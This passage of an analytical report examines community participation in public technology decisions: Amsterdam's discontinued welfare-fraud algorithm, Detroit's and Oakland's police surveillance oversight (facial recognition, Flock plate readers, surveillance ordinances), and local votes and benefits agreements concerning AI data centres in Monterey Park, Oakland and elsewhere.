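In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council discussed the evaluation in early 2024, held a technical session in March at the request of two parties, and agreed with the decision on 17 April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the final shelving in autumn 2024, but its methodology and the city both date the alderman's decision to November 2023.)

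The Participatieraad got the result it wanted 20 months after asking for it, but its advice was probably not the main cause, since the city had already gone ahead against that advice once. Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination, and he later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and would very likely have got them if the pilot had gone well.

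De Zwart's advice may have had more influence, since it arrived just before the decision, but the bad results came at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The Participatieraad's influence was probably indirect. It had put the risk of discrimination on record before the first test, which made a biased result harder to excuse.

The Participatieraad said that the city should not score applicants like this at all, but the city decided only that this model had not passed its test. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has said the city will not use AI to evaluate applicants again, but also that perhaps it was "not yet" the time. A future alderman could try again with a better model without breaking any rule.

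The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. When the project ended, the decision went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to them. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Van der Vliet did not defend the old system either, and said that the Participatieraad had always called it discriminatory. The city's tests of its caseworkers may be the project's most useful result, if anyone acts on them.

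### Whom the council spoke for

The about 35,000 people receiving welfare in Amsterdam at the end of 2024 had not elected the Participatieraad. The mayor and aldermen appointed its members, normally from its own nominees. Smart Check also dealt with applicants, some of whom had never received welfare and never would. In Stoecker's terms, applicants were a constituency with no organisation of their own.

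Representation is a common problem for such bodies. Schaap, Otto and colleagues (2023), in *Cliëntenparticipatie*, studied Dutch client councils for the social affairs ministry. In their survey, 52 per cent of municipal policy advisers (33) and 49 per cent of councils (42) named representativeness as a problem, though many municipalities did not answer. People with a migration background, people who read poorly and people who struggle to organise their affairs were less likely to be members. Some were ashamed of being on welfare, while others saw the council as part of a municipality they distrusted. Policy papers were often too complicated for them.

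Clients who did join could also struggle to be heard alongside organisations. One client told the researchers that representatives of interest groups talked more easily, which left her feeling she had no voice. The same survey suggests the Participatieraad's experience was fairly typical, since 49 per cent of the councils said municipalities involved them too late and 47 per cent said their input had little effect.

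Schaap and colleagues describe client councils in general, and Amsterdam's may have been better than most. But if it was similar, the people the first model wrongly flagged most often were among the least likely to have a seat on it. The city could have asked them directly, for instance by interviewing applicants it had investigated and cleared. They might have disagreed with the Participatieraad, because a fairer screening process could have spared them an investigation.

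This is a reason to ask more people while still considering the council's advice. Anyone can assess whether profiling 1,000 applicants to find 30 frauds is proportionate, whoever raises the question. Representativeness would matter more if the council had a veto, because its members would then be deciding for everyone else.

The city council abolished the Participatieraad on 24 January 2024. The explanatory note to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation which found that the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. For the next year the city consulted client organisations without a standing council, including in the months when elected members were deciding what to do with the algorithm.

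The city set up the replacement, an advisory council called the Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam, in January 2025. The mayor and aldermen appoint its six to 12 members and an independent chair under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Former members of the Participatieraad cannot join, because, the city says, other people need a turn. The new council gets more help than the old one did. City staff explain policy questions, organise meetings and draft the advice according to the members' wishes. This should make taking part easier for people who struggle with policy papers, though members may be less blunt when the city's own employees are writing for them.

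In October 2025 the city widened the council's membership. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) admits former clients, professionals and volunteers with relevant experience, and aims for at least six members who are clients or represent client organisations. The 2015 ordinance had reserved at least a third of the seats for clients themselves. The new target could be met with six representatives of client organisations, none of whom currently receives welfare. The city must still consider the council's advice but may reject it.

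## Police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland

The Detroit Community Technology Project builds technology itself, whereas Amsterdam's Participatieraad could only advise on a system that somebody else was building. The project helps residents set up internet networks for their own neighbourhoods, and has also campaigned against the Detroit police's use of facial recognition.

### A neighbourhood network and a police network

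The neighbourhood networks share a few fast connections among many homes, mostly by wireless. The Detroit Community Technology Project's *Digital Stewards Program* describes the original plan to divide three one-gigabit lines among 150 households at 25 megabits per second each. If all 50 households on a line used it fully at once, each would get only 20 megabits per second, but that rarely happens.

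Residents known as digital stewards build the networks and sign up their neighbours. The project's *Equitable Internet Initiative* reports that it trained 45 stewards across three neighbourhoods in 2017. The 20-week course covered community organising as well as wireless engineering. Five apprentices in each neighbourhood then worked 20 hours a week on the network. By the end of the pilot in 2018, the project had connected more than 150 homes. A later expansion in Southwest Detroit costs households $10 a month without a contract, according to Michigan Central, whose building carries some of the equipment. These numbers are small for a city of more than 600,000 people, but the project had trained people who understood networks and knew their neighbours.

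In January 2016 the Detroit police began Project Green Light by connecting cameras at eight gas stations to police headquarters. They had noticed that a quarter of the city's violent crime happened within 500 feet of a gas station. By June 2019 more than 550 places had joined, including churches and reproductive health centres.

A business that joins must pay $1,000 to $6,000 for the cameras, signs and a green light, and then more than $1,600 a year to store the video. In return, the police give its emergency calls priority. The police and the city decide where the cameras point, and staff at a "real-time crime center" watch the video. In 2018 the mayor planned to make the scheme compulsory for shops that stay open late.

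These details come from Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues (2019), in *A Critical Summary of Detroit’s Project Green Light and its Greater Context*, which the Detroit Community Technology Project published. The report drew on interviews the project and its partners held with more than 130 residents of Detroit, Los Angeles and Charlotte. Interviewees linked the collection of their data to lost benefits, insecure housing and trouble finding work. They wanted others to see them but did not want to feel watched. The interviewers sought out marginalised adults, so the interviews do not measure what Detroit as a whole thought of the cameras.

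The report's criticism of the crime figures is stronger. According to the police, violent crime had fallen by 48 per cent since 2015 at the first eight sites and by 23 per cent at all sites. But the police chief confirmed that nobody had compared Green Light sites with similar places that had no cameras, and crime in Detroit had been falling since at least 2007. The police had also picked gas stations because crime there was high, and places with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards even without cameras. The figures therefore don't show whether the cameras worked.

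Urban and colleagues wanted the city to spend money on housing, education and affordable water instead. They questioned the police's definition of the problem as how to watch dangerous places more closely.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

In 2017 Detroit signed a three-year contract worth just over $1 million with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition software. The city had asked for a system that could scan at least 100 live video feeds. The software could compare faces with a state collection that covered almost every Michigan resident and included 8 million criminal photographs and 32 million from driving licences and similar records.

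Pandey and Saxena say that the city signed this contract without public input or council approval. Urban and colleagues describe the bidding and the contract but do not say whether the council voted on it. But many residents certainly found out late. Data for Black Lives' *Detroit on a journey to be seen*, an account by organisers, says Detroiters learned only in 2019 that facial recognition had been part of the programme since 2017.

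The city objected when researchers at Georgetown University drew attention to the contract that year. Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network* reports that officials said the police did not use real-time facial recognition. This is compatible with the contract, because a city can buy a feature and leave it switched off. But a draft police policy would have allowed facial recognition at protests with senior officers' approval, and would have made the head of the facial recognition programme responsible for handling complaints that the programme was biased.

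The Detroit Community Technology Project joined an ACLU-backed coalition that asked the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, to reject the policy. In September 2019 the board approved a narrower version that banned live facial recognition and limited searches to still images in investigations of violent crime and home invasion. Opponents had won these restrictions, but they had asked that the police stop using the software altogether.

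The software also produced false leads against Michael Oliver and Robert Williams, who are both Black. Police charged Oliver with stealing a teacher's phone, and the case collapsed when his lawyer showed that the software had identified the wrong man, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Detroit Real-Time Crime Center*. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his family for a watch theft he had not committed.

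The contract came up for renewal later that year. At the council meeting on 29 September, Tawana Petty, who had worked on the project's report, said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The council renewed the contract.

Williams sued, and settled with the city in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence. The department had to train officers in the technology's limits and review earlier cases in which it had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

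The settlement did not end facial recognition in Detroit, but it addressed the police's use of line-ups to confirm matches. A line-up is poor confirmation because the software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness may make the same mistake. Petty and the other campaigners had spent years at public meetings, but the court-enforceable rule came from one man's lawsuit over his own arrest. Their work may still have helped, since it made it hard for the city to claim by 2024 that it had not been warned.

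### What the two ordinances require

Detroit's city council adopted its Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in May 2021. Mary Sheffield sponsored it, and the vote was unanimous, according to the Tenth Amendment Center's *Detroit City Council Passes Ordinance to Create Oversight and Transparency* (2021). Civil rights groups had been promoting such laws, and Pandey and Saxena count 25 American jurisdictions that had one by 2021.

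Oakland's law came out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that the city and its port had planned. CityLab (2019) reports that activists warned of mass surveillance, and that e-mails later revealed an intention to spy on protesters. The council scaled back the project and asked a temporary committee to write rules for it. This worked well enough that in January 2016 it created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission with nine volunteer members. The council passed the surveillance ordinance in May 2018.

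The table compares the text of the City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) with the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

| | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the council votes | The department publishes a report at least 14 days before the first hearing; police write theirs with the Board of Police Commissioners | The department sends an impact report and a use policy to the Privacy Advisory Commission, which has 90 days to recommend adopting, changing or rejecting the policy |
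| What the council must find | Benefits outweigh costs, rights are safe, and use will not discriminate or have a disparate impact | Benefits outweigh costs, rights are safe, and no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well |
| Emergency use | "Exigent circumstances", undefined; 30 days, with repeated extensions of up to 30 days each | Danger of death or serious injury, or of losing evidence about it; ends with the emergency. A separate exception covers some events with 10,000 or more people |
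| Secrecy agreements | Allowed for police if three-quarters of the council agree | Void if they conflict with the ordinance |
| Later review | Annual report on technology bought in the previous year | Annual report on every approved technology; the council must repeat its cost-benefit decision and can end the use |
| Enforcement | Discipline for staff | Anyone can sue; people unlawfully surveilled can recover at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more |

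Petty supported the Detroit ordinance early on but objected to its emergency exception. In BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough?*, she warned that the police would define an emergency themselves, get approval in closed session, and then get one extension after another. She said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena repeat her description.

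The ordinance's text supports most of this. It does not define an emergency, so the department decides first whether there is one, and it does not limit the number of extensions. But the council must grant each extension, and the board must also be asked when the extension is for the police. The ordinance provides for a closed session only when council members have questions about the report a department files afterwards, and the council must agree to the session. Oakland's definition of an emergency is much clearer, although it too relies on the police's good-faith belief that one exists.

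Other parts of Detroit's ordinance may matter more. If the council approves a secrecy agreement, the police department no longer has to make any of the public disclosures the ordinance requires. The annual reports on use cover only technology "procured at any time during the previous calendar year". Read literally, this would not require a report on cameras or software bought in 2017, unless the city had bought more of them. The ordinance also gives residents no right to sue if they think the police have broken it.

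Two years after the vote, BridgeDetroit reported that the ordinance had largely failed to create oversight. Police tools had multiplied, and advocates blamed loopholes and missing data. The ordinance does at least let residents read about proposals before the council votes, which they could not easily have done in 2017. In 2025, city departments published reports on cameras for buses and on a police proposal for a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones.

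Oakland's ordinance also bans some technology outright. The city had already prohibited facial recognition, and in January 2021 the council extended the ban to other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their voice or walk. It banned predictive policing as well, because software trained on arrest records can repeat the racism in past arrests. No department can get around these bans by writing a better use policy. A future council could repeal them, but would have to do so in public.

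### Oakland's commission and the Flock cameras

City staff must notify the commission's chair before they apply for money for new surveillance technology or invite proposals from suppliers, whereas Smart Check's developers first met Amsterdam's Participatieraad about two years into their work. The commission then reviews the technology again each year. The council must consider the commission's recommendation but can decide against it, so this is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even though the law makes it hard to skip.

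Much of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's work is uncontroversial. In June 2026 it voted 5–0, without discussion, to accept a report on police requests for footage from cameras used to detect illegal dumping, according to its *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026). Its largest recent dispute has been over roughly 290 cameras made by Flock Safety, a private company. The cameras photograph the backs of passing vehicles, and software reads the number plates so police can look up where a car has been. The California Highway Patrol manages the network.

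The Oakland police wanted a two-year contract of their own, with about 40 more cameras. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal because of privacy concerns, the Piedmont Exedra reports. In November about 200 people signed up to speak at a meeting of the council's public safety committee, which split 2–2. On 16 December the full council discussed the roughly $2.2 million contract for four hours and approved it 7–1, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*.

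The contract then stalled. The council's vote only authorised the city administrator to sign it, and in late August 2026 it was still unsigned. The local reporter behind the Oakland Observer had confirmed this with the police and told the Oakland Review of Books (*What's with Oakland's Flock contract?*, 2026) that nobody seemed to know why. One guess was that the city was awaiting the outcome of a lawsuit. The extra cameras had not appeared, so opponents had got part of what they wanted, though possibly not because of their opposition. The existing cameras were probably still running under an agreement with the Highway Patrol.

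The existing cameras recorded about 638 million number plates in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day, which is 6,000 a day for each camera. The public knows this because the ordinance requires an annual report. Checking searches of a database that size would be very hard for anyone, and the commission's members are volunteers with no full-time staff.

Lawsuits have partly made up for this. In 2021 Secure Justice, a non-profit run by the commission's then chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. In November 2025 Hofer sued the city again, alleging that the police had not followed their own rules, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). The right to sue lets Oakland's residents act when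 the commission cannot get answers, if they have the time and a lawyer.

A case the commission heard in July 2026 shows how much it relies on the police to check themselves. Between October 2024 and November 2025, a regional intelligence centre in California searched Oakland's Flock data 374 times, including 226 searches related to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, a federal agency. The centre had also let another intelligence network run searches through it, and the police judged that some of these broke California's law on sharing plate data.

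The police discovered the centre's searches in an internal audit, cut off its access and later refused to restore it. These were the right steps, but the searches had gone on for a year. The draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) record that the commission asked for more information in the next annual report. In November 2025, the month the police cut off the centre, a police official assured the public that the department had kept agencies outside California from accessing its data. That may have been true of direct access, but it would not have told residents that a centre inside the state was searching on others' behalf.

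The commission has also been losing members. In September 2025 two of its nine seats were vacant, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). A year later it had six members, only three of whom had been there the year before. It needs five for a quorum, so two absences would cancel a meeting. Under the ordinance, a department can go straight to the council if the commission has not made a recommendation within 90 days. An understaffed commission could therefore lose its say without the council voting to take it away. The commission's September agenda included agreements with two federal agencies and a new police tool for extracting data from cars.

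### The case for the cameras

Some residents of the same neighbourhoods want these tools. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists victims' advocates, Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP among the contract's supporters. This is the seller's own account, but KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate* also reported divisions among residents.

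Supporters of these tools argue that violence and theft do the most damage in poor neighbourhoods, and that refusing a useful tool also harms people. The police's practical case, set out in a council resolution on plate readers, is that the technology lets officers spend their limited time on more serious calls. If a camera finds the car used in a shooting, officers may not have to stop every similar car in the area, which would also be intrusive. Facial recognition can give detectives a name when they have only a picture.

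One Oakland resident wrote to the council that correlation doesn't prove causation, but thought crime had fallen too much, and too soon after the cameras arrived, to be a coincidence. The resident also wanted strict limits on storing and sharing the data. This position is reasonable, but crime fell across the United States in the same period, which weakens the evidence from timing. A better test would compare streets with and without cameras, and count how often a search led to a conviction.

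Even if a tool solves crimes, its benefits have to be weighed against its effects on everyone else. Nearly all of the 638 million records are about people nobody suspected of anything. Some residents think this is a small sacrifice, while others fear the records will help the federal government find immigrants or protesters. Evidence about crime cannot settle that disagreement, so it matters who decides.

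### Testing the legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena had disputes like these in mind when they argued that demands not to deploy a system tend to get lost in official records. They call this the legibility trap in their October 2026 study. An agency chooses its categories for recording participation before it meets the public, so a statement that a system is racist may not fit any of them.

Their 22 documents concern Detroit, Oakland and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each one, they noted whether residents' words appeared as quotations, paraphrases or numbers, and where. They also looked at the language officials used for public input and for their own decisions, and at what people had said elsewhere that the official document left out.

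Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score the risk to a child when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county reported that community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings about the project. But its evaluation lists the people consulted as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents mention families only as subjects of the data.

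In a separate study, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign that parents were failing. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this objection as a point to consider or reject. An ethical review that the county published argued instead that it would be ethically problematic not to use the most accurate tool available. This argument replaces the question of whether poverty should count against a family with the question of whether poverty predicts anything.

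A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation. Hotline workers reduced the gap to 9 per cent by using their own judgement.

The evidence from Detroit is thinner. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council reduced Petty's statement about racism to a preference that the wishes of crime victims could outweigh. But their source for the meeting is a report by the radio station WDET, which they treat as the official record. A journalist chose the quotations in that report, so they cannot show what the council's own record included or whether other members answered Petty.

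The council may also have considered Petty's argument and found it unpersuasive. Tate could have understood her and still thought that catching violent criminals mattered more. People who lose a vote have not necessarily been filtered out of the record. One would need the full transcript to check whether anyone who voted yes addressed the evidence of racial bias. If nobody did, Pandey and Saxena's reading would be much more convincing.

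Oakland, which they did not discuss, provides a useful test. The ordinance gives the commission a formal way to register refusal, by recommending that the council reject a policy. In October 2025 the commission voted against the Flock contract, and its objection reached the council, which approved the contract anyway. The better form preserved the objection but did not give the commission power to block the contract.

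Pandey and Saxena say Oakland partly escapes the trap because its law provides a "binding no", an outside body to hold the police to account, a burden of proof on the city and a yearly review. The ordinance's text supports the last two fairly well. However, the binding no belongs to the elected council, not the commission, and residents have one only where the city has broken the law and they can persuade a judge.

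The study is limited by its choice of contrasting cases, and also because Pandey and Saxena interpreted the documents without measuring how often two readers would agree. They say a case where good co-design alone, without outside legal power, made a public agency answer to a community would prove them wrong. They found none in the research they reviewed. But such a case would mainly test whether participation needs legal power, and much less whether records filter out objections.

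Their practical advice is sounder than their general theory. They want agencies to publish demands for non-deployment along with other dissent, and governments to pay for independent reviews. A city could add a line to its form for people who want no system at all, and require officials to answer them in writing. This would cost almost nothing, and it would make it easier to tell afterwards whether officials had rejected an objection on its merits or never considered it.

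### A ledger for participation

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposes a more technical measure, a "participation ledger" that software can read and outsiders can audit. Each entry records who took part, what they agreed to and how they were paid. It also links their contribution to a specific change in the system and to a test of that change, which people can rerun whenever the supplier updates the software.

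Suppose Oakland's commission asked the police to block searches on behalf of federal agencies. The ledger would link this request to the new setting in the Flock system. The test would submit a forbidden search and check that the system refused it. If an update later broke the setting, the test would fail and everyone could see which promise the city had stopped keeping. An annual report might not reveal this for months. (The test would not catch a regional centre that gave a false reason for a search, so auditors would still have work to do.)

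The ledger also has two features that give participants something in return, and a commission of unpaid volunteers could use both. "Capability vouchers" let authorised community representatives restrict or pause part of a system. "Participation credits" are payments to people when a test they contributed remains useful.

Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban planning projects that used AI, and has so far checked only that entries fit the required format. No city has tried the ledger on a police system. The vouchers would work only where an organisation had agreed to honour them, through its own policy or a contract, so a police department that did not want its cameras paused could decline to issue any.

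Pandey and Saxena's criticism applies here too. The ledger is best at tracing requests that lead to changes in a system, and it has much less to trace when people demand that there be no system. Oakland could make up for this by writing the commission's right to pause a technology into the ordinance and using the ledger to check that the police complied. It would also need to pay someone to run the tests.

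## Local votes and agreements on AI data centres

Residents are more likely to notice a data centre that trains and runs AI models than new software at a police department, because a data centre needs land, permits, a large supply of electricity and a way to cool its machines, often with water. A speaker at a workshop that Caltech hosted for local leaders said that local governments are often the first to see a proposal and get little state or federal guidance.

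Suitable sites are limited. Developers came to Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles, partly because the electricity company had recently upgraded a nearby substation to roughly double its capacity, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*. A developer who loses such a site may have to start again elsewhere.

A town's say over a data centre depends on its zoning code. If the code allows data centres "by right", officials have to approve any project that meets the written standards. If it requires a special-use permit, they hold public hearings and can refuse the project. Harrisonburg, Virginia, moved to require such permits, as Tech Policy Press' *Local Governments Are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* reports. Many codes do not mention data centres, so the first proposal often leads to a moratorium,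 a temporary halt on permits while staff write rules.

This power gives communities little control over the AI itself. A city that bans data centres can still buy a welfare algorithm that runs on servers in another state, and its residents can still use the same chatbots as everyone else. Accepting a data centre doesn't give the city any say over how companies build or use the models inside it.

### How Monterey Park's campaign began

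Monterey Park originally allowed data centres. City staff explained at Monterey Park City Council's *MPK City Council Meeting* (2026) that a 2023 plan permitted them in one commercial area, and that 2024 rules let the council approve them in Saturn Park, a business park. The investment firm HMC StratCap bought land there in December 2024. One of its executives later said the city had given assurances that a data centre was viable.

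The firm proposed a building of nearly 250,000 square feet, less than 500 feet from the nearest home. It would have used three times as much electricity as the entire city, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*. The firm promised more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, over 200 construction jobs and a public park.

Many residents heard about the project only at the end of 2025. LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center* reports that Steven Kung, who lived about 1,300 feet from the site, learned of it from a social media post after it had been in planning for about two years. He joined a new group called No Data Center Monterey Park, which worked with a regional organisation, San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action. They knocked on doors, produced material in English, Chinese and Spanish, and collected nearly 5,000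 signatures, according to e-mc2.gr's *Rage against the machine*.

The campaigners also held teach-ins where, according to Resilience, residents learned about the risks of data centres and how to comment at a council meeting, and discussed better uses for the vacant business park. This resembles the popular education that Stoecker recommended, except that the organisers had already decided to oppose the project. The developer promised strictly regulated diesel generators, efficient cooling and no more noise than a typical commercial area, but it had done little to reach residents before the campaign started.

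On 21 January 2026 hundreds of people came to City Hall, and nearly 80 residents spoke at a meeting that ran past midnight. Much of their anger was at the council. One woman told members that she had dinner with them and went to their events, and asked why she hadn't known. Councilmember Elizabeth Yang, whose mother lived within a mile of the site, credited residents with "feeding us good information" and came out against data centres. The council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium and told staff to draft a ban.

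### The measure and what can undo it

In March the council put a permanent ban, Measure NDC, on the June ballot. It also extended the moratorium to January 2027 and ordered work on a separate ordinance, because HMC StratCap had threatened to sue. The city attorney, Karl Berger, called this the "belt, suspenders and girdle approach", according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*. Berger advised that changing the land-use section of the city's general plan required a ballot because voters had approved that section in 2020.

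Residents affected the wording as well as the decision. CALÓ News reports that the draft measure covered only projects of an acre or more, but the council removed that threshold on the night of the vote, after speakers questioned the language. In April a resident noticed that an old table in the zoning code still permitted "data processing facilities" in one district, and staff recommended deleting the entry.

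The adopted text, an exhibit to the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R6* (2026), bans data centres of any size throughout the city. It defines a data centre as a building or dedicated space housing "a large group of networked computer systems" for storing, processing or distributing large amounts of data remotely. The draft ordinances exempted server rooms that a business or institution uses for its own work on the same site.

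HMC StratCap withdrew its application in March and did not campaign against the measure, which passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88 per cent, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Many reports give 86 per cent, from an early count. It was the first data centre ban that American voters enacted directly.

The margin probably overstates the city's support for the ban. It faced no organised opposition, and the ballot question stated that the ban would protect air, drinking water and public health. More than half the residents are immigrants, and those without citizenship could not vote. Even so, a fairer question probably would not have changed the result.

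A future council cannot repeal the measure, but a simple majority of voters can. A court could also strike it down, and its text requires the city to interpret it consistently with state and federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that councilmember Jose Sanchez wanted a public vote partly because he thought it would carry weight in court. His argument is stronger politically than legally, since a law that conflicts with state law is invalid even if it is popular.

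### Oakland's pause and decisions elsewhere

Oakland has not yet decided whether to ban data centres. Its council voted 7–0 for a 45-day moratorium in October 2026 (Russell, 2026, *Oakland becomes latest in Bay Area to enact moratorium*). On 10 November it unanimously extended the moratorium by ten and a half months. City staff will use the time to study options, including an outright ban (Yassin, 2026, *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/15/2026*). The moratorium binds the city, unlike a recommendation from its Privacy Advisory Commission.

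These periods come from section 65858 of California's Government Code, which Yassin (2026), in *Fife’s Moratorium Legislation Forwarded to Full Council*, identifies as the basis for the moratorium. The section lets a city stop a land use for 45 days, then extend the halt by ten and a half months and again by up to a year, with a four-fifths vote at each step. Oakland therefore has to settle on permanent rules by late 2028 or let developers apply again.

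The project that started the dispute is much smaller than Monterey Park's. The Behring Company wants to turn a former supercomputing complex downtown into an "AI campus" with a 20,000-square-foot data centre. Oakland already has a 122,000-square-foot data centre. The company's chief executive, Colin Behring, says the new one would mostly serve the campus and that neighbours would notice little change. Some of the usual objections to huge data centres are therefore weaker here, though the moratorium also covers any larger project proposed later.

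*Oakland versus AI Goliath* (Lansing, 2026) reports that campaigners surveyed 424 people in west Oakland after knocking on more than 2,400 doors. Of those surveyed, 73 per cent supported a permanent ban on AI data centres and 2 per cent opposed one. The true level of support could be quite different, because the interviewers opposed the project and got no interview at most doors. But the survey reached people who would never have sat through a council meeting.

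Other places have regulated data centres instead. In June, Birmingham, Alabama, passed an ordinance at a meeting that lasted nearly five hours, while residents waited outside and in holding rooms for a chance to speak (GovTech's *Birmingham, Ala., City Council Addresses Data Center Vote* (2026)). *Before Breaking Ground*, a September 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, found 23 zoning ordinances and 14 moratoria among the 42 local measures it reviewed. The ordinances often treat data centres as industrial buildings, require a special permit, and set limits on noise, water and distance from homes.

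In Port Washington, Wisconsin, two-thirds of voters backed a rule requiring the city to get voter approval before offering a data centre developer a tax incentive. The rule does not stop developers from building there.

In November 2026, voters rejected or restricted data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't predict how the average town would vote, but they do show that Monterey Park was not an isolated case.

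### Community benefits agreements

A town willing to host a data centre can negotiate a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, jobs or limits on harm in return for support or permits. These agreements can be private, with residents' groups, unions and other local organisations, or public, with a local government. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* notes that private agreements are still rare for data centres.

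The Federation of American Scientists found eight such agreements in its first search, some only through public records requests. Its later study compares ten. All ten are between developers and local governments, and most have another name, such as "development agreement". The table summarises the findings.

| Place | Promises with numbers | Reports and checks | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
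| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for local and clean energy funds; at most 20,000 gallons of water a day | Annual energy report; noise tests only after the city complains | Time to correct the breach, then court; a letter of credit secures the money |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life; 15 jobs per phase | Annual job and wage figures | City can end the agreement or sue |
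| Pima County, Arizona | Forecasts of jobs and tax revenue only | Annual renewable energy certificate | Non-binding mediation over renewable energy |
| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year in place of tax; an estimate of 50 jobs | Financial records kept for seven years | City can reclaim tax breaks if the centre closes for over a year |
| DeKalb, Illinois | 100 feet between the centre and homes | Developer can redact or withhold requested documents | Damages or termination |
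| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station; 60 decibels at the edge of residential property | No continuing reports | Mediation, then court |
| St. Louis, Missouri (not final) | Almost $16 million; half its energy from renewables within five years | Annual electricity, water, heat and noise reports | Payments for missing jobs or tax revenue |
| El Paso, Texas | $800 million of investment; 50 jobs | Job reports; one escorted inspection a year | Smaller tax rebate or termination |
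| Warrenton, Missouri | 70 jobs averaging at least $100,000 a year; $45 million for the sheriff | None listed | Extra payments for missing jobs |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million; 55 decibels at the boundary | Noise checks under a separate ordinance | Arbitration, then damages |

The agreements are most precise about money. Limits on noise, water and energy appear less often, and many have no figure that anyone could check. Only the Lancaster and St. Louis agreements cover electronic waste. In its summary, the Federation of American Scientists states that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements, but its entries for El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis describe financial penalties for missing job targets.

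St. Louis has the clearest penalty. From 2029, the city will compare the tax revenue from the data centre with the forecast for that year, and the developer will pay $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. If the forecast were $40 million and the actual revenue were $30 million, the developer would owe $1.5 million. The city would still be $8.5 million short, but the developer would have a reason not to inflate the forecast.

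Lancaster's agreement is the best known and more detailed than most, but Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* finds that it often relies on flexible language instead of measurable standards. The agreement also has no community body to check compliance. The local group Lancaster Stands Up complained that the city had kept the public out of the negotiations until the last minute.

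This is a general problem with public agreements. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centres have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to the World Resources Institute, so residents may learn the terms only a few weeks before the vote. OpenAI has since pledged to stop using such agreements in its data centre deals, according to a headline listed in Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026). Private agreements let residents' groups negotiate for themselves, but they can also bargain in secret, and it may be unclear whom they represent.

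An agreement can also reduce a town's power to change its rules later. DeKalb's agreement exempts the developer from ordinances that the city adopts afterwards. Frederick County breaches its contract if it passes new rules that restrict the project. Developers understandably want to know the rules before they invest billions, but if residents discover a problem a few years later, their council may have already given up the power to fix it.

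The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that legislation is stronger than these agreements because it applies to every project. Officials interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists preferred to use both, with an ordinance setting the minimum and a contract adding promises specific to the site. They also advised towns to decide, before a developer arrives, whether they want data centres. As the study describes them, none of the ten agreements restricts what the computers may be used for.

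### The arguments for and against hosting one

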